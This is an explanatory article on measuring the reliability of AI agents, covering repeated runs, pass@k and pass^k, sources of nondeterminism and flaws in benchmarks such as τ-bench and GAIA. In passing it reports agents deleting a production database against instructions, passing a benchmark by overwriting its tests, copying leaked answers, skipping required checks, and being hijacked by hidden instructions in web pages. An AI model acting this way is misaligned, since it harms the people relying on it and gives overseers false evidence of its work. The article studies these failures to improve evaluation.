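# Measuring the Reliability of AI Agents: Repeated Runs, Uncertainty and Judge Models

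## What reliability means for an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it use tools and act over many steps. For example, it can search a database, change a booking and then write to the customer about the change. A reliable agent does the same task equally well each time, copes with small changes in its surroundings, signals when it may have failed, and does little damage when it fails. Developers have mostly judged agents by their average success rate on a set of test tasks. Measuring reliability also requires repeated attempts at the same task, an estimate of how much chance has affected the result, and often grading by a second language model, which makes mistakes of its own.

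### One request to an airline

A customer asks an airline to move a basic economy ticket to another flight. The airline's policy forbids this change, though it lets customers cancel some basic economy tickets and book again. An agent that handles the request well looks up the reservation, explains why it cannot make the change, offers to cancel and rebook if the rules allow it, and waits for a clear yes before it changes the booking database. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark, or standard set of test tasks, built from cases like this one. The task is difficult partly because the tool for changing flights does not enforce the policy, so an agent can make the forbidden change without seeing an error message.

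The language model in this agent only reads and writes text. The software around it, the *scaffold*, gives the model its instructions and the airline's policy, lists the tools it may call, carries out each call, returns the result, and keeps this loop going until the conversation ends. Any test of an agent therefore tests the model and scaffold together, as Anthropic's guide for developers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, points out. Changing the scaffold can change the cost substantially even when accuracy barely changes. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a large comparison of agents, the model GPT-4.1 scored 50.3% on one benchmark at a cost of about $110 with a scaffold from the company Hugging Face, and 49.7% at about $74 with the leaderboard's own scaffold.

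A *task* is one test item. It has a starting state (here the database with the customer's reservation in it), an instruction (what the customer wants) and a rule for success. A *run* is one attempt at a task, and its *trajectory* is the full record of that attempt, including every message, tool call and tool result. Under the rule that Yao and colleagues use, a run succeeds if the database at the end matches the one correct final database and the agent's messages contain any facts the customer needed. The agent's account of what it did does not count. In Anthropic's example, an agent ends by saying it has booked a flight, but success depends on whether the reservation exists in the database. The *success rate*, or accuracy, is the share of runs that succeed.

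### Two agents with the same average

Two agents can have the same 60% success rate on a set of ten tasks but differ in how consistently they solve each one. Suppose a steady agent always solves the same six tasks and always fails the other four, while an erratic agent has a 60% chance of solving any task on every run. If each agent runs every task five times, the steady agent succeeds in exactly 30 of the 50 runs and the erratic agent in about 30. But the steady agent passes all five runs on 60% of the tasks, while the erratic agent does so on only about 8%, because its chance of passing all five runs of a given task is 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.078. A tester who ran each task only once would see scores of around six out of ten for both agents and couldn't tell them apart.

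In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) use this contrast to argue that the steady agent is far more manageable. Its developers can find the four failing tasks and fix them, or pass such requests to a member of staff. The erratic agent can fail on any task, so its developers can't single out a kind of request to hold back. The argument holds as long as someone can recognise a failing kind of request before the agent starts on it, which is easier with ten test tasks than with real customers. If someone can easily check results and try again, the erratic agent is better, because it has a 99% chance of solving any given task at least once in five attempts, while the steady agent never solves the four it fails. A programmer with good automatic tests might therefore choose the erratic agent, but an airline customer usually gets only one conversation,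 with no chance to try again.

The average also doesn't measure how serious the failures are. Rabanser and colleagues imagine two file-management agents that each succeed on 80% of tasks. One occasionally misnames a folder or puts a file in the wrong place, which takes seconds to correct. The other has twice permanently deleted documents from a shared drive, and once overwrote a configuration file that took engineers hours to reconstruct.

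### Four dimensions from safety engineering

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University studied how aviation, nuclear power, the car industry and several other fields judge systems whose failures can kill people. They found four recurring concerns (consistency, robustness, predictability and safety) and turned them into measurements for agents. In *New Paper*, an essay for general readers, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan compare these concerns to what people expect of a dependable coworker. They suggest that accuracy is about how often an agent fails, while reliability is about the nature of its failures. That distinction is a little too simple, since the safety measurements count how often an agent breaks a rule as well as how much harm follows.

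*Consistency* is how similar an agent's results, steps and resource use are when it repeats the same task. Standards for flight software require deterministic behaviour, and the safety systems of a nuclear plant must act reproducibly and within tight time limits. Language models vary from run to run, so consistency in agents is a matter of degree. An airline agent that approves a refund in three runs out of five and refuses it in the others exposes the company to complaints, and perhaps lawsuits, from customers in identical circumstances. Resource use can also vary widely. The same request to a data-analysis agent might use 1,000 tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write) one day and 50,000 the next. High consistency is undesirable for some uses, such as brainstorming, where a tool that returns the same ideas every time is of little use.

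*Robustness* is how well an agent's success holds up when the wording, tools or data formats change but the task does not. Aircraft makers test for a similar property when they expose equipment to extreme temperatures, vibration and lightning, because it must also work outside ideal conditions. The closest engineering standard is probably ISO/PAS 21448 for road vehicles, which deals with failures that occur even though every component works as designed. Agents often face this problem. For example, if a flight database starts returning dates in a new format, an agent may book the wrong day even though nothing has broken.

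Nuclear engineers list the ways a plant can fail and estimate the probability of each. Aviation authorities classify hazards from minor to catastrophic and require the most severe to be the rarest. Rabanser and colleagues base *predictability* on these practices, but the connection is looser here. In a nuclear plant, the engineers know how the system can fail. To measure an agent's predictability, researchers ask the agent how confident it is after it finishes a task, then check how well that confidence distinguishes its successes from its failures. Engineers could understand an agent's weak points well even if its stated confidence were worthless. Users still need some warning when an agent may be wrong. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer, without any sign of doubt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, and a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible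 for the advice.

The fourth dimension, *safety*, here means only limits on how much harm a failure does. Aviation is again the example, with a target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. For agents, Rabanser and colleagues measure how often an agent violates a stated constraint, such as checking a caller's identity, and how serious the violations are. They leave the result out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide the danger of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%. They have in mind cases like Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a company's production database despite instructions that forbade it. A benchmark with a few dozen tasks is far too small to test for one failure in a billion, so agent evaluation can adopt aviation's principle of weighing consequences but not its standard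 of proof.

The scheme covers only ordinary variation and accidental faults. It doesn't cover deliberate attacks, such as a web page with hidden instructions meant to hijack the agent, or whether the agent's goals match what its users want. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could be consistent, robust and well aware of its own limits while pursuing the wrong aims.

### How this differs from reliability engineering

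Reliability engineers define reliability as the probability that a system will do its job without failing for a stated time under stated conditions. They use this to derive quantities such as the mean time between failures. The definition requires a clear account of what counts as a failure, a known distribution of the demands the system will meet, and a bounded set of conditions.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that agents do not yet satisfy any of these requirements. An agent can reach the correct result by an unsafe route, so reasonable people may disagree about whether it failed. It may also meet web pages and requests that nobody listed in advance, and the software, data and users around it change over time. They therefore offer what they call a working operationalization, a set of scores that make agents comparable now, while the formal framework is still being developed. However, these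 scores, which range from 0 to 1, do not translate into a number of failures per thousand customers.

Their scheme is closer to what engineers call dependability, which covers reliability, safety, availability (whether the system is up) and maintainability (how easily someone can repair it). They leave out availability and maintainability because they see these as properties of the servers, not of the agent's behaviour.

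In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, a perspective paper by three reliability engineers, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) define the scope of reliability differently. They keep the classical definition, with its stated period and stated conditions, and add a separate requirement for evidence. Their six dimensions are the four from Princeton plus recoverability and governability. Recoverability is whether people or software can detect, stop, reverse or contain a failure, and how long that takes. Governability is whether an organisation can audit the agent's decisions and constrain them over time. They also say that the conditions specified in a reliability claim should include hostile ones.

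The disagreement is partly about what is being assessed. Rabanser and colleagues assess a model and its scaffold on a benchmark. Pan and colleagues assess the whole deployed system, including its permissions, its monitoring and the staff who supervise it. For example, an airline about to deploy an agent needs to know whether it can undo a mistaken cancellation within a minute. That depends mostly on the airline's software, so the airline can't find out by comparing models.

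The second difference is in what counts as a failure. Pan and colleagues count a correct answer reached through invalid reasoning as a failure, and they count it as a success when a system notices that its reasoning lacks support and hands the case to a person. A plain success rate would often count the first case as a success and the second as a failure.

Pan and colleagues also apply the classical approach to a case where the records exist. Companies that test self-driving cars on California's roads report each exit from autonomous mode and the miles driven. Using 479 such exits from four companies between 2017 and 2019, the researchers estimated the number of exits per mile and how that rate changed from month to month. The rate fell for Cruise and Pony AI and showed no clear trend for Waymo and Zoox. Developers of agents could use tool calls or hours of work in place of miles, but few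 record how much work their agents do alongside the failures, so incident counts usually can't be converted into rates.

### Dependable agents and repeatable measurements

In statistics and psychological testing, *reliable* instead describes a measurement that gives the same answer when repeated. A dependable agent and a repeatable measurement can each occur without the other. Each time a tester runs the erratic agent a few thousand times, its success rate will be very close to 60%, so the measurement is reliable even though the agent is not. The steady agent gets the same result every time it repeats a task, but it may solve four or eight of ten newly chosen tasks, depending on which ones the tester picks. Pan and colleagues warn that rankings of agents shift similarly with the sample of tasks, the mix of easy and hard ones, the running time allowed and the judge, a language model that grades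 the agent's work.

A test has *validity* if it measures the right thing. Repeating the test does not show that it is valid, because an invalid test can still give perfectly stable results. If a task's answer key is wrong, for example, a correct solution fails in every run. Rabanser and colleagues cite an audit by Cuadron and colleagues that found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench. *Benchmark*, a page on the Princeton group's website about the original airline tasks, lists incorrect answer keys, contradictions in the policy and ambiguous descriptions among the faults.

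Invalid tasks distort some measures of an agent more than others. An agent that correctly solves a task and is confident in its answer looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. When Rabanser and colleagues compared the full set with the 26 tasks that had passed the audit, accuracy was clearly higher on the audited tasks, and predictability improved more than any other dimension. Consistency and robustness did not reliably improve.

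An agent can be graded wrongly even when the answer key is sound. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking task in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, by finding a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result than the expected one. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their success rule may also wrongly pass an agent that processed a return without first asking for the customer's explicit consent, as their retail policy requires, because the final database is the same either way.

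### The Princeton study and its two benchmarks

Rabanser and colleagues tested their four dimensions on two benchmarks with very different tasks. One is *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023), a set of 466 questions for general-purpose assistants, each with one short correct answer that a program can check by a near-exact match. An easy question asks how many people enrolled in a particular clinical trial on acne patients, according to the website of the US National Institutes of Health, and the answer is 90. A hard one refers to a NASA photograph of two astronauts and asks for the surname of a third astronaut and the number of minutes he spent in space. The questions come in three levels, from those that need at most one tool and about five steps to those that need any number of tools and steps. They are more laborious than difficult, and people answered 92% of them correctly. Rabanser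 and colleagues used the 165 questions in the public validation set. GAIA gives an agent few chances to do harm, because it involves looking things up and working things out, and Mialon and colleagues deliberately left out actions such as posting a comment or booking a meeting.

In τ-bench, the agent talks with a customer simulated by another language model and uses tools to read and change a company's database while following a written policy. The original benchmark has 115 tasks in an online shop and 50 at an airline. The Princeton study uses only the 26 verified airline tasks.

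The study covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid 2026. The oldest include Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4 Turbo, and the newest include GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model attempted every task five times under unchanged conditions, for a total of 955 runs per model. The researchers then repeated the tasks with reworded instructions, simulated tool failures and altered data formats. They asked each agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after it finished, and used a language model to search the trajectories for rule violations.

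Two design choices limit how far the results generalize. Rabanser and colleagues used a single scaffold for each benchmark, one that performed well on it, and they say that other scaffolds could produce quite different reliability profiles. They also set the temperature to zero wherever they could. Temperature controls how much chance enters a model's choice of each next word, and at zero the model always picks the most likely one. Runs still differ at zero because of tiny rounding differences in the arithmetic and changes in the load on the provider's servers. Developers who need a higher temperature to get the best accuracy can expect less consistency than the study found. Users cannot set the temperature of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, so these ran on their providers' default settings. Some of the difference in consistency between reasoning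 models and ordinary models may therefore come from the settings. The airline results also rest on only 26 tasks, so one task that flips from failure to success moves the score by almost four percentage points.

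## Deciding what counts as success and checking the tasks

Every measure of reliability starts with a pass or fail verdict on each run, so testers first need a rule for deciding it. "The agent handles the refund properly" is too vague, because two people could apply it to the same run and disagree. A more precise rule is "The database shows a $120 refund to the original card and no other change", which a program can check. Testers mostly check the final state, run automated tests, look for an exact answer, apply rules about the trajectory, or use a judge, and they often combine these methods.

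### What each kind of rule misses

A final-state check, like the one in τ-bench, fails good work if a task has several acceptable outcomes and the tester recorded only one, and it misses damage to any records it doesn't cover. It can also look for the wrong sign of success. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) describe an example from CVE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents attack websites. In one attack, the agent has to pause the site's database by making it run a SLEEP command. The check looked only for that word in the database log, so an agent could pass by putting it anywhere in a query, even where it would never run. This raised measured performance by 32.5 percentage points.

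Automated tests suit agents that write code. SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from open-source projects, counts a fix as correct if the repaired code passes a set of tests. Tests rarely cover every situation, and research that Zhu and colleagues cite found that agents could pass without a correct fix on 5.2% of the tasks. Tests can also be too strict. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026), a study of such benchmarks, describes tests that require the exact wording of an error message that the task never mentions, so an agent that fixes the bug still fails if it words the message slightly differently.

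For questions with short answers, like those in GAIA, a program can compare the reply with an answer key. It has to accept different ways of writing the same answer, such as "90" and "ninety". Some benchmarks only check that the correct answer appears somewhere in the reply, so they also accept "it is not 90" or a list of every possible answer. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could pass 2% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 3.6% of its retail tasks by printing the whole database.

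Rules about the trajectory require or forbid particular steps, such as looking up a reservation before cancelling it. They catch problems that the final state can't show, but they can also fail an agent that took another legitimate route or broke an unimportant rule. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) looked for breaches of procedure in τ²-bench runs that had perfect scores. Some were worth knowing about, such as 11 cases in which an agent did arithmetic without the calculator tool its instructions required. But 128 of 140 runs by Claude also broke a rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message. Counting every breach as a failure would fail nearly all of Claude's runs for a habit that doesn't necessarily affect the customer.

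A judge model can grade work that a simple program can't, such as whether an explanation was clear. It can also miss an obvious violation when the conversation is pleasant. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) describes an agent that cancelled a reservation against the airline's policy and ended the conversation politely. The judge passed the run, but the final-state check failed it.

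For an agent that changes records, a sensible default is to check the final state and add trajectory rules for the few steps that could do real harm if the agent skipped them.

### A right result without the required check

Suppose a customer gives a reservation number, says they booked this morning, and asks to cancel. The airline allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking. The agent cancels at once, without looking up the booking date. The customer was telling the truth, so the database ends in the correct state and the run passes, even though the agent would also have cancelled for a customer who lied.

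Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Miss*, find such cases using software that turns a written policy into short programs, called guards, for each tool that changes the database. After a run, they replay the guard for each change the agent made and note what information the guard needs, in this case the booking date. They then search earlier in the trajectory for a tool call that would have supplied it. If there is none and the final state is still correct, they record a near miss.

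Rabinovich and colleagues ran six models four times on each of 50 corrected τ²-bench airline tasks. Near misses occurred in 8 to 17% of the runs in which the agent changed the database. Im quotes this figure as a share of state-changing calls, but it is a share of runs. Those runs include some that failed for other reasons, so the share among successful runs is higher for at least some models. *PolicyGuide* (2026) counts calls, and only in runs that passed. It found that a plain agent had skipped a required lookup before 25.4% of its changes in the airline tasks and 47.6% in the shop tasks.

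These rates depend heavily on the detector. For *Near-Miss*, one researcher labelled about 400 runs by hand and found near misses in 7% of them. Search code written by Claude Sonnet 4 matched those labels exactly, but code written by GPT-5.1-Codex flagged 17 to 20% of runs because it often missed a lookup that the agent had made. Agents most often skipped checking whether a new flight was still available. The benchmark had no dedicated tool for this check until the researchers added one, although an ordinary flight search would also have satisfied the guard.

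A near miss did no harm in the run where it occurred, so it makes sense to report it separately from the success rate. But the run passed only because the customer was honest, which an airline can't count on.

### Faulty tasks that look like unreliable agents

The count of 24 faulty airline tasks out of 50 comes from *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which reviewed every τ-bench task by hand. In one shop task, the answer key has the agent exchange an item for an identical one, although the policy requires a different version of the product. An agent that follows the policy fails this task in every run, so it wrongly appears incapable.

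Vague instructions can make an agent look erratic when the fault is in the task. Cuadron and colleagues found that 31 of the 50 airline instructions and 53 of the 115 shop instructions lacked necessary detail. For example, a customer asks to pay with "the credit card" but has two on file, and the benchmark accepts only one. An agent that picks a card at random passes about half its runs.

Correcting the airline tasks moved GPT-5 from last to first among the three models tested. Its score rose from 45.3% to 78.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 51.3% to 72.1% and Qwen3-Thinking from 49.3% to 58.5%. Some of the rise probably comes from clearer instructions, since the corrections added missing details as well as fixing the answer keys.

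The company policy can also be ambiguous. Under the airline's policy, customers can't change a basic economy flight, but they can upgrade it to a higher cabin, where changes are allowed. The policy has no rule on whether a customer may upgrade in order to make the change. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, found that gaps like this affected seven of τ²-bench's 50 airline tasks. Results on those seven varied 1.62 times as much between runs as results on the other tasks. That comparison probably overstates the effect, because Cao confirmed gaps only in tasks with at least one failed run. Any task that every model always passed had no variation and went into the comparison group.

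The two audits disagree on what counts as an error. Under the policy, an agent may compensate a customer for a delayed flight "after confirming" the facts "and changing or cancelling" the reservation. In one answer key, the agent gives the customer a certificate without changing or cancelling anything. Cuadron and colleagues call this key wrong, while Cao treats the rule as ambiguous. τ³-bench, the next version of the benchmark, revised 29 of the 50 airline tasks, including all seven of Cao's, but left the policy unchanged. As a result, two tasks that depend on the upgrade question now have opposite answers, each set by that customer's instructions. Cao argues that one clarifying sentence in the policy would have settled both tasks and any future ones like them.

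### Results on the clean tasks

The Princeton group published results for all 50 original airline tasks and for the 26 clean ones on separate *Benchmark* pages. The table gives the average over the 13 agents on each page. All the measures except the success rate run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Measure | All 50 tasks | 26 clean tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 44% | 62% |
| Calibration (how closely confidence matches success) | 0.54 | 0.68 |
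| Consistency of outcomes | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Robustness | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Safety | 0.89 | 0.92 |

Correcting errors in a benchmark's answer key can improve an agent's measured calibration. Suppose an agent correctly solves 45 of 50 tasks and says it is 90% confident on each, so its confidence exactly matches its success rate. If the answer key is wrong on 15 of the 45 tasks the agent solved, the benchmark records only 30 successes, or 60%, and the agent appears overconfident by 30 percentage points.

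Wrong answer keys have much less effect on consistency. An agent that gives the same correct answer five times will be marked wrong five times, and five failures count as just as consistent as five successes. Robustness compares the success rate under changed conditions with the rate under ordinary conditions, and a task that the agent fails under both adds no successes to either. The 26 clean tasks may be easier than the 24 removed, in which case better grading accounts for only part of the rise in success.

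### Answers within the agent's reach

An agent can also pass a sound task without doing the work. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the website that accompanies the study, describes three weaknesses in the group's GAIA test software that could lead an agent to the answers:

- Each task had a file that held both the question and the correct answer. The scaffold passed on only the part the agent needed, but the agent could open the folder that contained the whole file. The researchers removed the answers from these files.
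- The paths to attachments, such as spreadsheets, included the name of the benchmark, so an agent could work out which test it was taking. The researchers removed the name.
- Copies of GAIA's questions and answers are online, and in many cases the agent went straight to one of them. The researchers couldn't turn off web access, because many of the questions require it, so they blocked the common sites that host copies. An agent could still find a copy that isn't on the list.

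Leaks like these can make an agent look more consistent and better calibrated than it is, as well as more accurate. An agent that copies the answer will tend to be right every time and have good reason to be confident.

The same review found bugs that lowered the agents' scores. Every task with an Excel spreadsheet failed because the scaffold lacked software needed to open the file. A tester who saw only the scores might have concluded that the agents were consistently bad at spreadsheets.

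### A checklist, and an agent that does nothing

Zhu and colleagues turned problems like these into a checklist for people who build or use agent benchmarks. One part covers *task validity*, which means that an agent can succeed at a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to test. It includes checking whether the tester clears away files left over from earlier tasks and keeps the answers out of the agent's reach. Another part covers *outcome validity*, which means that a run passes the check if and only if the agent succeeded. The rest covers reporting, including whether the developers state known flaws, statistical uncertainty and the scores of simple baselines.

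Of the ten popular benchmarks assessed with the checklist, seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten fell short on reporting. In SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, an agent could score 100% without completing any job by overwriting the tests with one that always passes. OSWorld, which tests agents on ordinary computer use, relied on live websites, and changes to those sites had broken 13 of its 46 tasks for the Chrome browser. This lowered one leading agent's score on the Chrome tasks by 28 percentage points.

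The best-known example is an agent that does nothing. It passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 6% of its shop tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o had scored 35% on the airline tasks. Many of the airline tasks involve a request that the policy forbids, so the correct final database is the unchanged one. A good agent earns those passes by reading the policy and refusing, so it would be wrong to subtract 38 points from every agent's score. But a score near 38% is not evidence of ability. Correcting the answer keys doesn't solve this, because the database should stay unchanged in these tasks. The tester also has to check the agent's behavior, such as whether it looked up the reservation and explained its refusal.

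### What to do before the main runs

A tester can catch most of these faults with four steps:

1. Solve each task by hand, using only the instructions and tools that the agent will have, and put the solution through the checker. If a correct solution fails, the fault is in the task or the rule. It helps if two people do this separately. Where both follow the policy and reach different results, either clarify the policy or accept both.
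2. Run an agent that does nothing, and another that prints everything it can find. Report their scores next to those of the real agents.
3. Try the real agents on a small number of runs and read the trajectories of surprising results, such as an easy task that every agent fails or a hard one that a weak agent passes. Read the passes as carefully as the failures. A tester who investigates only failures will correct only the mistakes that lower scores, and so push the success rate up.
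4. Freeze the tasks, the success rule and the software versions before the main runs. If a fault turns up later, apply the correction to every agent's runs and publish the scores from before and after.

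## Running every task several times

Once the tasks and the success rule are sound, a tester can run each task several times and count the successes. The results usually vary, even though the agent, the instruction and the starting state stay the same.

### Why identical runs differ

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and at any temperature above zero it chooses among them partly at random. Two runs can therefore diverge at any token. A temperature of zero removes this randomness, but rounding in the arithmetic can still make runs differ.

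Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers affects the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is rounded away, while subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A model performs a huge number of additions for each token. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a slight difference in one sum can change which one the model picks, and the model then continues from different text.

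In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the AI company Thinking Machines says the order of the additions changes between runs mainly because the load on the server changes. Providers process requests from many users together in batches, and the load affects the size of each batch. The software splits up its sums differently for different batch sizes, so an agent's reply can depend on how many other people are using the same server. The company's post, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, rejects the common explanation that the main cause is graphics chips doing many calculations at once and finishing them in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines has released code that removes the dependence on batch size, but a tester who rents a model over the internet can't install it on the provider's machines.

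Variation between runs can be large enough to change grades. *Beyond Similarity Search* (2026) put 20 questions to three question-answering systems, three times each, at temperature zero. In 9 of the 60 combinations of question and system, the three attempts received different grades. Seven of the nine came from a system that writes its own database queries. On some questions, that system could decline to answer in one attempt and state something false in another.

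Tools also add variation. *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System* (2026) gave the same prompt ten times to a system that searches the web and writes a long report. Each report cited between 66 and 101 web addresses, but a typical pair of reports shared only about 1% of their combined addresses. Changes in the search engine's results and in what the model chose to search for could both produce such differences.

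The simulated customer in a customer-service benchmark may also word a reply differently or mention a detail at a different moment between runs. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) presents Thinkingbox, a benchmark of 507 business tasks developed with Microsoft, which limits this variation by fixing the customer's opening request. The customer reveals other facts only when the agent asks for them. If the customer invents a fact, the agent may fail through no fault of its own, so Li and colleagues had two judge models audit 19,390 customer messages. Two people then rechecked 120 of these messages and largely agreed with the judges about those rated as faithful to the facts, but much less about those rated as unfaithful. It is therefore hard to say how often the customer misleads the agent.

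A judge model's grades can also vary when it grades the same trajectory again. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) repeated a whole benchmark three times with each of two models, and the success rates had standard deviations (the typical distance from the average) of 1.21 and 0.70 percentage points. When the judge graded one fixed set of trajectories from each model three times, the standard deviations were 0.95 and 0.79 points. The judge may therefore account for much of the variation, though three repeats give only a rough estimate.

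Some runs fail because a server crashed or an account ran out of credit. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) recommends removing these runs before measuring the agent, and identifies them by signs such as exhausted credit or a lack of tool calls. But the agent can also cause either of these, by using up its credit repeating the same steps or by never trying a tool. Testers should therefore report how many runs they removed and why.

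### Passing at least once and passing every time

Suppose an agent succeeds in *c* out of *m* runs of a task. *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of *k* runs succeeds, and *pass^k* is the probability that all *k* succeed. To estimate them, the tester considers every possible group of *k* runs from the *m* recorded ones, and counts the groups that contain a success or consist entirely of successes. If C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and 0 when b is larger than a, the estimates for one task are:

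pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

The tester then averages each estimate over all tasks.

For example, if an agent succeeds in three of five runs and *k* is 2, the runs form ten pairs. One pair consists of the two failures, so the other nine contain at least one success and pass@2 is 0.9. Three pairs consist of two successes, so pass^2 is 0.3.

Putting the observed success rate of 0.6 straight into the probability formulas gives 1 − 0.4² = 0.84 for pass@2 and 0.6² = 0.36 for pass^2. This shortcut overestimates pass^2 on average, because the observed rate depends partly on luck and squaring it raises the lucky results by more than it lowers the unlucky ones. For example, an agent that succeeds half the time passes two runs in a row 25% of the time. If many testers each ran it five times and squared the rate they saw, their answers would average 30%, whereas the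 share of pairs of runs in which both succeeded would average 25%. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) states that the pass@k estimate from groups of runs also averages out to the true probability over repeated evaluations. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* estimates pass^k by raising the observed rate to the power k, with five runs per task, so its estimates will tend to be too high.

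A worse shortcut is to raise the average success rate over all tasks to the power *k*. For the steady agent in the earlier example, this would give a pass^5 of about 8%, which is the erratic agent's score, instead of the correct 60%.

The formulas require every run to start fresh. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that an earlier attempt must not change anything a later one depends on. If the first run cancels a booking and nobody restores it, the second run tests a different task. Also, *k* can't be larger than *m*, so five runs are not enough to estimate pass^10.

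### Which figure suits which use

pass@k suits work that someone can easily check and retry. The developers of *BC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for business software, left pass@k out altogether because repeated retries don't match how they expect people to use the agents. They report pass^5 from five runs, which is simply the share of tasks that the agent solved every time.

pass^k suits an agent that handles the same kind of request again and again without supervision. For an airline, pass^20 estimates the share of request types that the agent would get right for 20 customers in a row. An individual customer who has one conversation cares more about pass@1, the ordinary success rate.

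Agents can rank differently on these figures. Li and colleagues ran each Thinkingbox task 20 times. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of runs and Kimi-K3 in 57.4%. The gap was wider for tasks solved all 20 times, at 47.5% for Claude and 17.6% for Kimi. Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model, solved 89.4% of the tasks at least once but only 10.9% every time.

A low pass^20 doesn't necessarily mean that an agent is erratic. An agent with a 95% chance of success on each run would pass all 20 runs on only about 36% of tasks, and occasional mistakes by a judge can lower the figure in the same way. Results for different values of *k* aren't comparable, so a report of pass^k should always give *k* and the number of runs.

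### Sixty thousand runs on a coding benchmark

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much an agent's score varies between runs of the same tasks. The researchers, at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, tested three open-weight models on the 500 bug reports in SWE-bench Verified: Qwen3-32B, a version of it trained further for coding called DeepSWE-preview, and the larger Devstral-2. They ran each model with two scaffolds, a minimal one they wrote themselves and R2E-Gym, on which DeepSWE-preview had trained. They tested each pairing at temperature zero and at the temperature the model's developers recommend. Ten runs of every task in all 12 setups produced 60,000 trajectories.

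Within each setup, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Qwen3-32B with R2E-Gym averaged 23.9% at its recommended temperature, but its scores ranged from 21.4% to 26.4%. A developer who tested once before a change and once after it could report a gain of three or four points when nothing had improved. Running the benchmark more times makes this error less likely, and smaller gains take more runs to detect.

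Setting the temperature to zero, which testers may do to make results more repeatable, did not reduce the spread in any setup and increased it in several. It also lowered DeepSWE's score with the minimal scaffold from 31.4% to 20.4%, while Devstral-2 scored about the same either way.

An agent's overall score can move by only a few points between runs even when the results of many individual tasks change, because tasks that flip from failure to success mostly cancel out those that flip the other way. DeepSWE with R2E-Gym had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. The difference between the last two means that, in a typical set of five runs, about 37% of tasks would succeed in some runs and fail in others. Devstral-2 with the minimal scaffold was steadier, with 63.5%, 76.2% and 49.1% on the same measures, but about 27% of its tasks would still have mixed results.

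Bjarnason and colleagues also found that the first token at which two runs of a task differed typically came within the first 1% of the trajectory. For DeepSWE with the minimal scaffold, the median position of that token was fifth at the recommended temperature and 56th at temperature zero.

In one of their examples, the task was to add a method to the part of Django, a web framework, that splits long lists into pages. Two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature zero were identical for the first 93 tokens. Then one continued with a plan to search for the relevant class, and the other with a plan to check the Django source code. The first run searched a single file, inserted the new method in the wrong place and broke the program. The second searched a whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task.

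The example shows that a trivial difference in wording can lead to a different result, but not how often it does. The first thought can be worded differently in two runs that then follow the same steps. Bjarnason and colleagues expect runs of longer tasks to vary more, since early differences have more time to build up. That is plausible, but they didn't compare tasks of different lengths.

The three models are also weaker than the best available in late 2026, and stronger agents can be much steadier on some tasks. *cua-speedrun* (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra five times on 50 tasks from OSWorld, the computer-use benchmark. The model fully solved 42 tasks every time, two in four of the five runs, and six in none. By contrast, *AgentLens* (2026) ran the mid-range model GLM-5.1 five times on 32 coding scenarios, and half had mixed results. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), which covers four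 tasks, 42% of the combinations of agent setup and task reached the end in some runs but not in others. The figure ranged from 18% to 72% depending on the task, so a tester can't assume that an agent steady on one benchmark will be steady on another.

### A deployed system that searches documentation

In *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026), who work at Adobe, studied a deployed system that answers questions about a company's software products by searching the documentation and writing a reply. The model determines what to search for, how many searches to run and when to stop. The researchers ran each of 739 questions ten times. They had matched each question to one page that answers it, and counted a run as a hit if the system retrieved that page.

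The system found the right page in 61.5% of runs. It succeeded at least once for 69.4% of the questions, and all ten times for 50.9%. So for nearly a fifth of the questions, it found the page in some runs but not others.

These search results don't determine whether an answer is correct. The system can answer correctly from another page, or retrieve the right page and still answer incorrectly. Gupta and colleagues therefore also had a judge model compare every pair of replies to the same question. The judge classified 8,092 pairs, about a quarter of the total, as giving different answers. The wording varied much more than the meaning, so comparing the exact text would have greatly overstated the inconsistency.

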